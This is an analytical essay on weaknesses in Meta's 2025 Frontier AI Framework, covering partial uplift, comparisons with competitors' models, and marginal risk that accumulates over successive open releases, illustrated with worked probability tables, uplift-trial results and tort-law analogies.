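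Meta published little about the results of its cyber evaluations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' reporting in July 2025. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the cyber evaluations in Meta's Llama card as having "minimal details" and no quantitative results. The entry for another developer lists 58 hacking exercises, three simulated networks and 39 other challenges, and cites seven pages of a published report.

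This did not break a promise, because Meta didn't commit in the framework to publishing a model's level. It said it planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers. If Meta applied the framework to Llama 4, the release implies it judged the model moderate, at least after mitigation. Without Meta's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether Llama 4 lacked the enabling capabilities, gave too little uplift over existing models, or reached moderate only because of its safeguards.

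Meta may also have decided that the framework didn't apply to Llama 4. In the introduction, Meta says the framework covers its forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the appendix defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. Only the first definition covers a model that equals its best rivals, and neither covers a model that trails them. Llama 4's release is consistent with a moderate rating or with no rating.

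## February 2025: the objection that partial help does not count

Three days after Meta published its framework, the Center for AI Policy objected that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold for certain safeguards if it helped with one important step of an attack but lacked the abilities for the rest. The group pointed to a passage in which Meta describes checking a model for "all of these enabling capabilities", meaning the abilities someone would need from the model to carry out a threat scenario.

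The worry is reasonable, because attackers rarely need a model to do everything. They bring their own skills, money and equipment, and may be stuck on a single problem. A model that solves that problem could help them more than one that is mediocre at every stage.

However, the passage describes Meta's first round of tests and doesn't define the thresholds. A model that lacks some of the capabilities may never get the further test for the critical level, so the Center for AI Policy is mostly right about that level. But the high level covers any model that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" needed for a catastrophe, and a model can do that for one task without helping with the others.

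Another critic noted that "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable" are very different standards and asked which one Meta meant. The critic thought "significant uplift" was a reasonable bar, if Meta really applied it. Meta uses "significant uplift" in its rule on release and "uniquely enable" in its rule on development. The objection about partial help is therefore strong against the rule on development, but it succeeds against the rule on release only if Meta's evaluators fail to look for partial help.

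### An attack in three steps

Suppose attackers must complete three steps to carry out a threat scenario. Without a model's help, 10% complete the first step, 50% of those complete the second, and 20% of those who complete the second also complete the third. Multiplying the three rates gives a 1% chance of completing the whole scenario. The table shows what happens when a model helps in different ways.

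| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Large help with step 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Perfect help with step 2 | 10% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| Slight help with every step | 20% | 60% | 30% | 3.6% |

In the second row, the model helps with only one of the three steps and could not carry out the attack alone, but it makes success eight times as likely. Help with step 1 matters most because attackers usually fail there. A model that guaranteed success at step 2 would only double the overall rate.

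In the second row, attackers sometimes succeed without the model, so it isn't critical. But raising the success rate of an essential task from 10% to 80% is surely a significant improvement, so Meta should rate the model high and not release it.

The last row is a harder case because no step improves by more than 10 percentage points. An evaluator who judged each task separately might call every gain insignificant and rate the model as moderate risk, but together the gains make the attack 3.6 times as likely to succeed. Evaluators have good reason to combine the steps before they decide, because Meta defines uplift as help "towards execution of a threat scenario".

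Researchers use the same multiplication to model real cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the success rates for each phase of an attack on a computer network and gets 8.4% for the whole chain. It also estimates the same quantity from test results for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and gets 60%. The paper calls this sevenfold gap an open question and does not use the 8.4% in its main estimates of harm. The multiplication shows why help with one step can matter, but it may be a poor way to calculate the actual risk.

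One weakness of the test is that it treats every step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about a target. If a model of the attack already puts the chance of successful reconnaissance at 100%, AI cannot raise it. Yet better information could help the attackers get past antivirus software later. An evaluator who only checked whether attackers completed the reconnaissance would find no uplift.

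### Whether anyone looks for partial help

A model can give significant uplift without Meta finding out, because Meta's first round of testing is for a full set of enabling capabilities. The model in the second row of the table would be very good at one capability and poor at the others, so it could look harmless in that round.

Meta's rules allow evaluators to study partial help but don't require it. Meta doesn't restrict the more detailed tests, which separate high from moderate risk, to models that have every enabling capability, but it says only that these tests "may include" uplift studies.

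Checking for a complete set of capabilities makes most sense if the model works alone or the attacker contributes almost nothing. Some of Meta's scenarios involve experts. In one, a well-resourced and highly skilled group improves a medium-impact biological agent until it matches a high-impact one. Meta lists two example capabilities for this scenario, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the use of biodesign tools, which are software for designing biological molecules. Such a group probably already includes people with PhDs. A model that used the tools very well but fell short of PhD-level proficiency would lack one of the two capabilities, but it would still give the group the one the group was missing.

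Meta's list of enabling capabilities may also be wrong. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that there may be no minimal set of capabilities for a given harm, because different abilities could each be enough. They suggest that deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, and very good planning and delegation might each allow someone to develop an engineered pathogen. They were criticising Google DeepMind's framework, but the argument also applies to Meta, which defines enabling capabilities as those "essential" to a scenario. If there is more than one route, a model can lack a listed capability and still be dangerous.

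Collman and colleagues also complain that companies, including Meta, don't account for the possibility that tests miss a capability. A test shows the least a model can do, since a later user may get more out of it through fine-tuning or better tools. This is a particular problem when a test is meant to show that a model lacks an ability.

Evaluators do have a method suited to partial help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published two months after Meta's framework, describes "bottleneck assessments". Experts first identify what stops people from causing severe harm, and evaluators then test whether the model removes that obstacle. For instance, if novices fail because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether a model lets them carry out laboratory protocols. This would detect the model that helps only with step 1, but it could miss the one that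 helps slightly with every step. The forum's other method, simulating a large part of the scenario from start to finish, is better suited to that case.

Meta's 2025 framework required neither method. Meta's April 2026 replacement includes a bottleneck test for cyberattacks, which checks whether a model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers.

### Barriers that may not last

Meta's rules also allow for a model that uniquely enables a threat scenario but only partly helps cause a catastrophe. Meta can move such a model down from critical to high if it finds another barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe.

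This has some logic, because the critical level covers scenarios that are "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophe, and finding another barrier shows that the original scenario was not sufficient. But it also means that Meta can continue developing a model that completely solves one essential part of the problem.

But barriers can fall. Suppose step 3 in the example is currently impossible because it needs a material that attackers can't get. The scenario then has no chance of success, with or without the model. A year later a new supplier starts selling the material, and the success rate of step 3 rises to 20%. An attacker now succeeds 1% of the time without the model and 8% with it. The critic who questioned Meta's two standards made this point about open weights. A company that can't take a model back has to consider which barriers will last, as well as which ones exist on the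 day of release.

The point is right, but the reclassification clause is not the most serious problem it exposes. A model that moves down from critical to high still can't be released, so the clause by itself only lets Meta continue development. Meta could protect the weights inside the company and reassess the model if a barrier fell.

The point is more damaging to the decision between high and moderate. Meta lets its evaluators consider practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting restricted materials. If they conclude that these obstacles keep a model's help from being significant, they can rate the model moderate, and Meta can publish the weights. The framework doesn't require them to estimate how long the obstacles will last. Meta said it might re-evaluate certain models after revising the framework, but a worse rating wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

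### Whether partial help could make a model critical after all

The commenter on *Meta Frontier AI Framework* argued that any saving "uniquely enables" an attack within some budget. If that is right, even slight partial help would make a model critical. The commenter cited the anthrax attacks as an example, which showed that people can already make biological weapons.

In the three-step example, suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and earlier attempts don't change the chance of success. Without the model, the success rate is 1% and attackers spend an average of $1 million per success. With it, the rate is 8% and the average falls to $125,000. A group with $200,000 can afford 20 attempts, so its chance of at least one success is 18% without the model and 81% with it. On the commenter's reading, the model uniquely enables the attack for a group with that budget.

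Meta's text doesn't support this for most scenarios, because an evaluator can't choose a budget afterwards to make the model decisive. Even the group with $200,000 has an 18% chance of carrying out the attack without the model, so it would be wrong to say that the attack would not occur without it.

The exception is a scenario in which the saving is itself what Meta wants to prevent, such as its scenario of faster work on a new biological agent. Suppose a model cuts the slowest stage of that work from two years to six months and does nothing else. The faster development wouldn't have happened without the model, so on a literal reading even this partial help makes the model critical. The cyber scenarios, which include a comparison to black-market prices, allow a similar reading. Partial help is therefore very unlikely to make a model critical in some scenarios but could do so fairly easily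 in others.

### What a trial of uplift can show

Whether the release rule catches partial help also depends on whether a study can detect it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices in this kind of laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

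The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

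The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial did provide evidence against very large effects. With an eightfold increase, like the one in the three-step example, more than half of the AI group would have finished, and the top of the confidence interval is well below that. The evidence applies only to novices working on these tasks with models from mid-2025, and several of Meta's biological scenarios involve highly skilled people.

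The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

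That tally is less impressive than it sounds because each figure counts everyone who got at least that far, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the range includes no benefit.

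The participants' experience suggests why help with the early steps did not lead to more finished work. People with AI ordered materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the argument that a lack of practical skill is a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge. But Hong and colleagues warn that their participants may not have got the most out of the models, and that newer models and better tools could change the result. They advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

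Measuring single steps makes partial help much easier to detect. By the standard formula, a trial of the whole three-step example would need about 130 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 1% to 8%. About ten in each group would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 80% in step 1. A small trial of the right step can therefore reveal uplift that a much larger trial of the whole scenario would miss. It can't show how many people would finish the whole scenario, so evaluators also need some evidence about the other steps.

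A result like that of Hong and colleagues would be awkward to use under Meta's rules. Their control group had no AI, while Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the control group to use existing AI models. More importantly, "significant" in Meta's table means uplift large enough to matter, while in a trial it means a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. If a trial finds no statistically significant difference, the uplift may still be large enough to matter.

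To use such a result properly, a company would have to decide in advance how much uplift it could accept, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that figure. Meta gave no figure. If it could accept a threefold increase in novices' success, the trial's main result would support a moderate rating for the models tested, at least on that measure, but if it could accept no more than a doubling, the result would leave the question open.

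## February 2025: the objection that a comparable model elsewhere cancels the risk

Besides the problem of partial help, the Center for AI Policy questioned what "uniquely" meant in Meta's framework. The group asked whether a new model would still uniquely enable a threat scenario if another model would enable it too, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon without any model. The group thought Meta's wording left both questions open.

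Two other critics raised related worries that week. One noticed that Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models, and concluded that Meta could release a dangerous model if an existing one posed the same dangers. The other feared that Meta would point to a risk in a competitor's closed model to justify publishing the weights of a similar model of its own, even though the open release would create new risks.

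The question about human experts is easier. Meta's biological scenarios specify the attackers, and two of the scenarios involve small cells with low or moderate skill. Experts who could make the weapon themselves don't change what such a cell can do, unless they join it. In the scenarios about highly skilled groups, experts who already succeed without AI would matter more, because the outcome would no longer be "net new" and Meta could drop it from its list.

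The question about other models is harder, because they can affect the result at four points in Meta's rules.

### Where other models enter the rules

| Part of the 2025 text | Meta's wording, in short | Possible effect of an equal model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "uniquely enabling" | The scenario would not occur without this particular model | The new model is not critical |
| Definition of an uplift study | The control group has existing resources, including AI models | The new model shows little uplift, which points to moderate |
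| "Net new" condition | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools | Meta can remove the outcome from its list |
| Definition of frontier AI | Models that exceed the most advanced ones | The framework does not cover the new model |

The definition of "uniquely enabling" nearly answers the Center for AI Policy's question. If a scenario would occur with another model, it would occur without "this particular model", so the new model isn't critical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) read the definition similarly in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They concluded that comparison with other models appeared to be a core part of Meta's approach, but they couldn't tell how Meta applied it in practice. The definition is in an appendix that Meta offers only as an aid to understanding, with a warning that the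 definitions may change. However, the main text doesn't define the phrase.

The control group matters more for open releases, because Meta uses uplift to decide which models it may publish and which it must withhold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. Meta, for example, defines an uplift study as having a post-AI baseline, but its table of risk levels mentions uplift without naming a baseline.

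The "net new" condition could have the widest effect because it applies to a whole outcome, not just one model. Suppose a competitor publishes a model that lets small, unskilled groups do the laboratory work for a known weapon. If that model counts as an existing tool, the outcome is no longer net new, and Meta can remove it and its threat scenarios. The framework would then not require Meta to test its next model for those scenarios, even if that model was far more helpful than the competitor's. Meta said only that it might remove such outcomes, and in 2025 it did not say whether "existing tools" included AI. Its April 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from this comparison.

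The appendix's definition of frontier AI is the weakest of the four. The framework's introduction contradicts it by also covering models that only match the best ones, and a statement of scope should count for more than a glossary. But a company looking for a reason to skip the assessment could still cite the glossary.

### How a model could go from critical to moderate

A comparable model also shows the gap between Meta's critical and high levels. Suppose a competitor's open model already lets a small, unskilled group carry out one of the threat scenarios, and Meta then builds an equally capable model.

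Meta's model isn't critical risk, because the scenario could occur without it. It isn't high risk either if that level's definition is read literally, because the definition excludes models that enable a scenario. That leaves moderate risk, which requires that the model give no significant uplift. If the control group can use the competitor's model, the uplift is close to zero and Meta may release its model. If the control group has no AI, the uplift is large and the model fits none of the three levels.

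Meta probably did not intend this reading of the text. The passage on thresholds, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes from page 12 of Meta's document, distinguishes high from moderate only by the level of uplift. It would make little sense for Meta to withhold a model that helps with a weapon but publish one that helps so much that the attacker succeeds.

However, closing the gap this way puts the model at the high level only if evaluators compare it with having no AI. If they compare it with the competitor's model, it still provides no significant uplift and is still rated moderate. Under that comparison, the same model could be critical if Meta finished it before the competitor and moderate if Meta finished it after, without ever being high.

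This is why the control group matters so much. The release rule reasonably covered cases of partial help that the narrow definition of "critical" left out. It can't cover this case if both rules use the same comparison, because a competitor's comparable model would keep both from applying.

### Two models that each make an attack possible

Part of the disagreement comes from a general difficulty with tests of necessity. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with open model A, open model B, or both.

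If only one of A and B were available, attackers would use it and still succeed 30% of the time. Neither model is necessary, so neither passes a test applied to one model at a time. But if neither were available, the rate would fall to 1%. Together the models add 29 percentage points of risk, yet under Meta's definition of "uniquely enabling", neither is responsible for any of it.

The result also depends on whether A or B is released first, because the first model adds all 29 points and the second adds none. One way to remove the effect of timing is to average over the two orders, which assigns 14.5 points to each model. If a company's limit were 5 points, both models would then exceed it. Meta's framework has no such method for dividing risk between models.

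The problem can arise even before either model exists. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that if companies took into account the increase in risk they expect from competitors' future models, each might behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. In the example, the developers of A and B could each decide to publish because the other was about to, although neither would have published alone. Meta's definition doesn't specify whether an expected model counts, even though a scenario that "would not occur" this month without Meta's model might well occur next year with another developer's.

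The same paper points out that a baseline of current AI could include the company's own systems or be limited to its competitors'. Meta's phrase "existing AI models" doesn't exclude earlier versions of Llama. If those count, Meta's last release could reduce the measured uplift of its next one.

### What tort law does with several sufficient causes

Courts have long faced a similar problem in tort law, which covers who must pay for an injury. They normally use a "but for" test, under which a person's conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Meta's phrase "would not occur without this particular model" has the same form.

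The test gives a strange answer when there are several sufficient causes. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires reach it together. Each person can truthfully say the house would have burned down anyway. American courts developed the "substantial factor" test for cases like this, under which both people can be liable if each fire played a substantial part in the damage, even though neither was necessary.

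In their brief, Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one company had protected him, the other four would still have exposed him to enough asbestos. Some courts would nevertheless hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims if several models contribute to the same harm, especially if a company had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a competitor's were weaker. They do not attempt a full legal analysis.

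The comparison is useful but doesn't settle the dispute, because courts decide who is responsible for harm that has already happened, while Meta has to decide whether withholding a model would prevent future harm. Someone can accept that two people who each started a fire should both pay for the house that burned down, and still point out that putting out only one fire would not have saved it. The legal cases show that a model can be a cause of harm even if it was not necessary for it, but they don't show that withholding the model would have done any good.

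The facts also differ, because both fires burned the house, while an attacker may use only one of two available models. If the attacker uses Meta's, only that model contributes to the attack. Under a substantial-factor standard, Meta would assess how much its own model contributes to a scenario, and a competitor's release of a similar model would not change the result. Meta's 2026 phrase "substantially contribute" is closer to this standard, although Meta doesn't present it as a legal test.

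### The defenders' reply

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most explicit case for considering competitors' safeguards. Williams and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that both companies' policies reserved the right to relax safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. Anthropic argued that it would then add little risk. OpenAI said that the other developer's decision would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk.

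This is a sensible argument about consequences. Safeguards take money and time, and a company that keeps them when they no longer protect anyone may lose ground to a less careful competitor. Similarly, in biosecurity, regulators may think that one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do, whereas work on a new pathogen adds a new danger. But Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories work under strict regulation, which AI developers mostly do not. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

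The defence also fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules better than Meta's. Both companies treated the comparison as an exception that applied after a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI said it would make the exception only if it had rigorously confirmed the other developer's release and judged that the exception would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the exception and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Pressing the government addresses the two-model problem directly, because a government can restrict both companies' models.

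Meta put the comparison with other models inside the definition of the threshold. If a comparable model exists elsewhere, Meta's model never reaches the critical level, so Meta has no exception to announce. Meta also set no conditions for deciding that another model was equivalent. Outsiders might see only a moderate rating, or no published rating, and not learn that the rating depended on a competitor's model.

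*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) overstates how common Meta's approach is when it claims that most safety frameworks measure how far a model "uniquely" enables a dangerous outcome, compared with existing open or closed models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models, but in quite different ways. Microsoft mentioned currently available open-weight models, while Amazon referred to "existing tools", which might or might not include AI.

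Even a company that wants to make a fair comparison may get it wrong. Developers struggle to measure their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards before it had established whether the model was capable enough to require them. Measuring a competitor's model is harder, since published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests, and the competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret. A company under pressure to publish also has an incentive to overestimate the competitor's model and underestimate that model's safeguards, because both mistakes make its own release look safer.

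The comparison is more reliable when the other model is open, because Meta could download it, fine-tune it and run the same tests on both models instead of relying on the competitor's claims.

### Which models are real substitutes

Whether withholding a model would prevent harm depends on what attackers could use instead. The defenders' case is strongest when another open model is equally capable and just as cheap to run, because anyone could download that model and withholding Meta's would achieve very little.

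Withholding a model might still reduce the risk of misuse when a comparable one is available elsewhere. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for that risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, and the same conditions apply to an open release. Attackers must know that the other model exists and can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and having both models must be no more useful than having one. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because two models with slightly different strengths can do more together than either can alone. A release by a company as prominent as Meta could also reach people who had never heard of the other model.

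These effects are probably small when the models are close substitutes and would rarely justify withholding a useful model. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that constantly shifting baselines may hide a rise in total risk across many releases.

The defence is much weaker if the other model is open but harder to use. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack. Only 50 of them can afford the hardware for an existing open model, while 800 could run a new, smaller one that is equally capable. Either model raises a person's chance of success from 1% to 10%. Before the new release, the expected number of successful attacks is 14.5, with 5 from the people using the existing model and 9.5 from the other 950. Afterwards it is 82, assuming the original 50 are among the 800. A test that compared only the two models' abilities would show no difference, although the new release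 led to more than five times as many successful attacks.

The size of the largest models makes this a practical concern. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. Perhaps only the last two groups could use a very large open model, at least until someone publishes a version that is easier to run. Meta's framework can account for this, because many of its scenarios specify the attackers' skill, resources or costs. If a small cell can't afford to run an existing model, a cheaper one from Meta could still uniquely enable that cell to carry out the scenario.

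The existing model might also be weaker than Meta's. If attackers can't carry out the scenario with it, Meta's model could be the first that enables them to, which would make it critical. If attackers already succeed 20% of the time with the existing model and 30% with Meta's, the new model isn't critical on a literal reading, but it adds 10 percentage points of uplift. Meta should then decide whether that uplift is significant, rather than dismiss it because a worse model exists.

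A closed model is the least convincing substitute for an open one if its developer monitors it well and shuts attackers out. Tse and colleagues point out that an open release reaches every type of user at once, with no way to exclude some of them.

If Meta had finished a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 and compared the two on a biology test, they would have scored about the same. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards, while anyone who downloaded Meta's model could have removed any safeguards it had. Meta could therefore have learned almost nothing from the equal scores about how much risk its release would add.

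Meta's definition of "uniquely enabling" handles this case correctly if its evaluators apply it carefully. If a competitor's safeguards reliably stop attackers, the scenario would occur with Meta's open model but not with the competitor's model alone. Meta's model would therefore be uniquely enabling, even though a closed model has the same abilities. The critic who feared that Meta would use a closed model as an excuse identified a likely misuse of the rule, but the wording doesn't justify it. The critic who objected to Meta's control group also recognised this distinction, and limited the objection to existing models that are similarly dangerous as deployed.

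The same point applies to uplift studies. If the control group may use a closed model, it should use the public version with all its safeguards. The other group should use Meta's model with its safeguards removed, since some people will run it that way after an open release. Giving the control group a closed model without safety filters would make Meta's model look less dangerous than it was. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to switch filters off. Hong and colleagues did so in their trial, but they aimed to measure what AI could add to what people can already find on the internet.

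A closed model with poor safeguards is a better substitute, but Meta would need evidence that attackers could get past those safeguards and keep doing so.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects part of this distinction in its treatment of security. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let companies consider existing open models when deciding how well to protect their own weights from theft. That makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free to download. It is less clear whether the code allows a similar comparison for other safeguards.

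### Who could still reach the critical level

Once an existing open model lets the attackers in a scenario carry it out, no later model can be necessary for that scenario, so none can reach Meta's critical level through it. On a literal reading, a later model could double the attackers' chance of success and still not be critical. It might reach the high level, but only if Meta considers the difference significant.

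The critical level would be even harder to reach if Meta also counted every closed model as a substitute, whatever its safeguards. A Meta model could then be critical only if it surpassed every other model in the relevant ability, which Meta was trying to keep from attackers.

The first model with a dangerous ability could meet Meta's test as written, so the text does not make the threshold unreachable. If Meta's model let an unskilled cell carry out complex laboratory work and no other developer's model did, the scenario would not occur without Meta's model. The model would then be critical unless Meta could reduce the risk in the deployment it proposed. The first open model with this ability could also qualify, even if closed models already had it, provided that their developers kept attackers out.

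But the first model to enable a threat scenario may not remain the only one. Suppose Meta rates a model critical and pauses its development, and three months later a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Meta had promised not to resume development until it found adequate mitigations, so the pause should continue. Yet the scenario could now occur without Meta's model, so the model no longer fits the definition of critical. If Meta rated it again and let the control group use the competitor's model, it could find no significant uplift and rate its own model moderate. Meta could then publish the same weights it had earlier considered too dangerous to keep training.

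## 2025: the objection that the baseline rises with every release

When a company compares each new model with existing ones, risk can build up even if every comparison is right, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking serious.

The *International AI Safety Report* made this argument in January 2025, shortly before Meta published its framework. It reported a high-level consensus in favour of judging open models by their marginal risk, and said that doing so helps keep restrictions proportionate to the danger. But it added that a company or regulator must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Otherwise, "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk" could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, which the report called a "boiling frog" scenario.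 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written by researchers at UC Berkeley, accepts that comparing a new language model with others can show what a particular release adds, but rejects this as the only comparison. A company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, and developers publish more models every year. The researchers object most strongly to justifying an open release by comparing it with the previous open release, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Meta's definition of an uplift study doesn't rule out such a comparison.

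### Ten releases of two points each

Suppose 1% of attackers succeed at a dangerous task without AI. Developers then publish ten open models, each of which raises the success rate by another 2 percentage points. Every developer withholds any model that would raise the rate more than 5 points above what the best existing model allows.

| Release | Success rate | Rise over the best existing model | Rise over the start |
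|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 21% | 2 points | 20 points |

No release breaks the rule, yet attackers end up 21 times as likely to succeed. If the developers had kept the original 1% as their baseline, the third release would have broken the rule, because attackers' chance of success would be 6 percentage points above that baseline.

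Adding the ten rises gives (3 − 1) + (5 − 3) + … + (21 − 19), which cancels to 21 − 1. As long as the task and the attackers stay the same, the small rises add up to the difference between the first baseline and the result with the latest model, regardless of how the models' effects combine.

The rule also treats identical models differently. If the developers had kept the first two models private, publishing the third would have raised the success rate by 6 points, from 1% to 7%, and they would have had to withhold it. Publishing the two weaker models first makes the same release acceptable, so a developer could get a powerful model past the rule by publishing intermediate versions along the way.

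The Berkeley researchers warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. The growth in the table is linear because the limit is a fixed number of points, but it would be exponential if the limit were a percentage of the existing risk. If each model could raise the success rate a fifth above the last model's, ten releases would multiply it by about 6 and twenty by about 38. The growth would have to stop at a success rate of 100%, but it could continue for long enough to matter.

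Small steps are also hard to detect. By the same standard formula as before, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect the last step in the table, from 19% to 21%, but only about 35 in each group to detect the whole rise from 1% to 21%. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor is therefore making the comparison least likely to reveal a problem.

Meta's 2025 framework has no 5-point limit, but it can fail in the same way. If the control group in an uplift study uses the best existing model, each of the ten releases adds only 2 points, which Meta could reasonably call insignificant, so all ten would be classified as moderate risk.

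The critical level doesn't help much either. Meta asks whether a threat scenario would occur without this particular model, but in the example the scenario becomes gradually more likely and no single model makes it possible. Meta didn't say how likely attackers must be to succeed before a scenario "would occur". If it had set the figure at 10%, for instance, the fifth release would be critical, because it raises the rate from 9% to 11%. It would be odd to treat that release so differently from the fourth, which added just as much, but at least the series would stop.

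### Rules that would stop the series

Several kinds of rule would have stopped the ten releases at some point, provided every developer followed them.

| Rule | First release it stops |
|---|---|
| No more than 5 points above the best existing model | None |
| No more than 5 points above the tools of a fixed date | Third |
| No more than 5 points above what people can do without AI | Third, or later if other tools improve |
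| No success rate above 10% | Fifth |
| No riskier than what already exists | First |

The last rule still uses a moving baseline. European transport regulation has a version of it called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If each new railway signalling system must be at least as safe as the last, the baseline can only move towards safety.

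A moving baseline makes risk accumulate only if the rule allows each release to add a little risk. A marginal-risk rule that allowed no added risk would have stopped the first model in the example.

However, GAMAB doesn't transfer easily to open models, because a new open model adds to those already available, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. A strict version of the rule would also block any model that helped attackers even slightly more than its predecessors did, which a generally more capable model will often do. Developers want an allowance for small increases for this reason, but they then need another way to limit the total increase.

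### OpenAI's fixed date

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated on 15 April 2025, does use a baseline of 2021. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. ChatGPT came out after 2021, so it and later chatbots don't raise the baseline. In the example, the third model would still be 6 points above the baseline, however many others had appeared in between.

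OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track. One of them is Meta's condition that an outcome be "net new". OpenAI kept most of Meta's wording, including the references to scale, attacker and cost. It added an example date for existing tools, those available "as of 2021", and a requirement that the outcome be impossible "without access to frontier AI". Under Meta's version, a competitor's model might count as an existing tool and remove an outcome from the list. OpenAI's version, published ten weeks after Meta's, prevents this. Meta changed its baseline for this condition a year later.

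OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for only some of its thresholds. For AI systems that speed up AI research, it compares a model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. Its "Critical" thresholds for biology and cyberattacks have no stated baseline. The biology threshold, for example, is met when a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Both work more like absolute limits, since they describe what a model can do without mentioning the alternatives to it.

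The High threshold for cyberattacks is less clear. It covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", with no date attached to "existing". If an earlier model had already removed a bottleneck, someone could argue that a later model doesn't meet the threshold because the bottleneck no longer exists. OpenAI probably didn't intend this reading, because its examples, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, describe abilities a model can have regardless of what earlier models could do.

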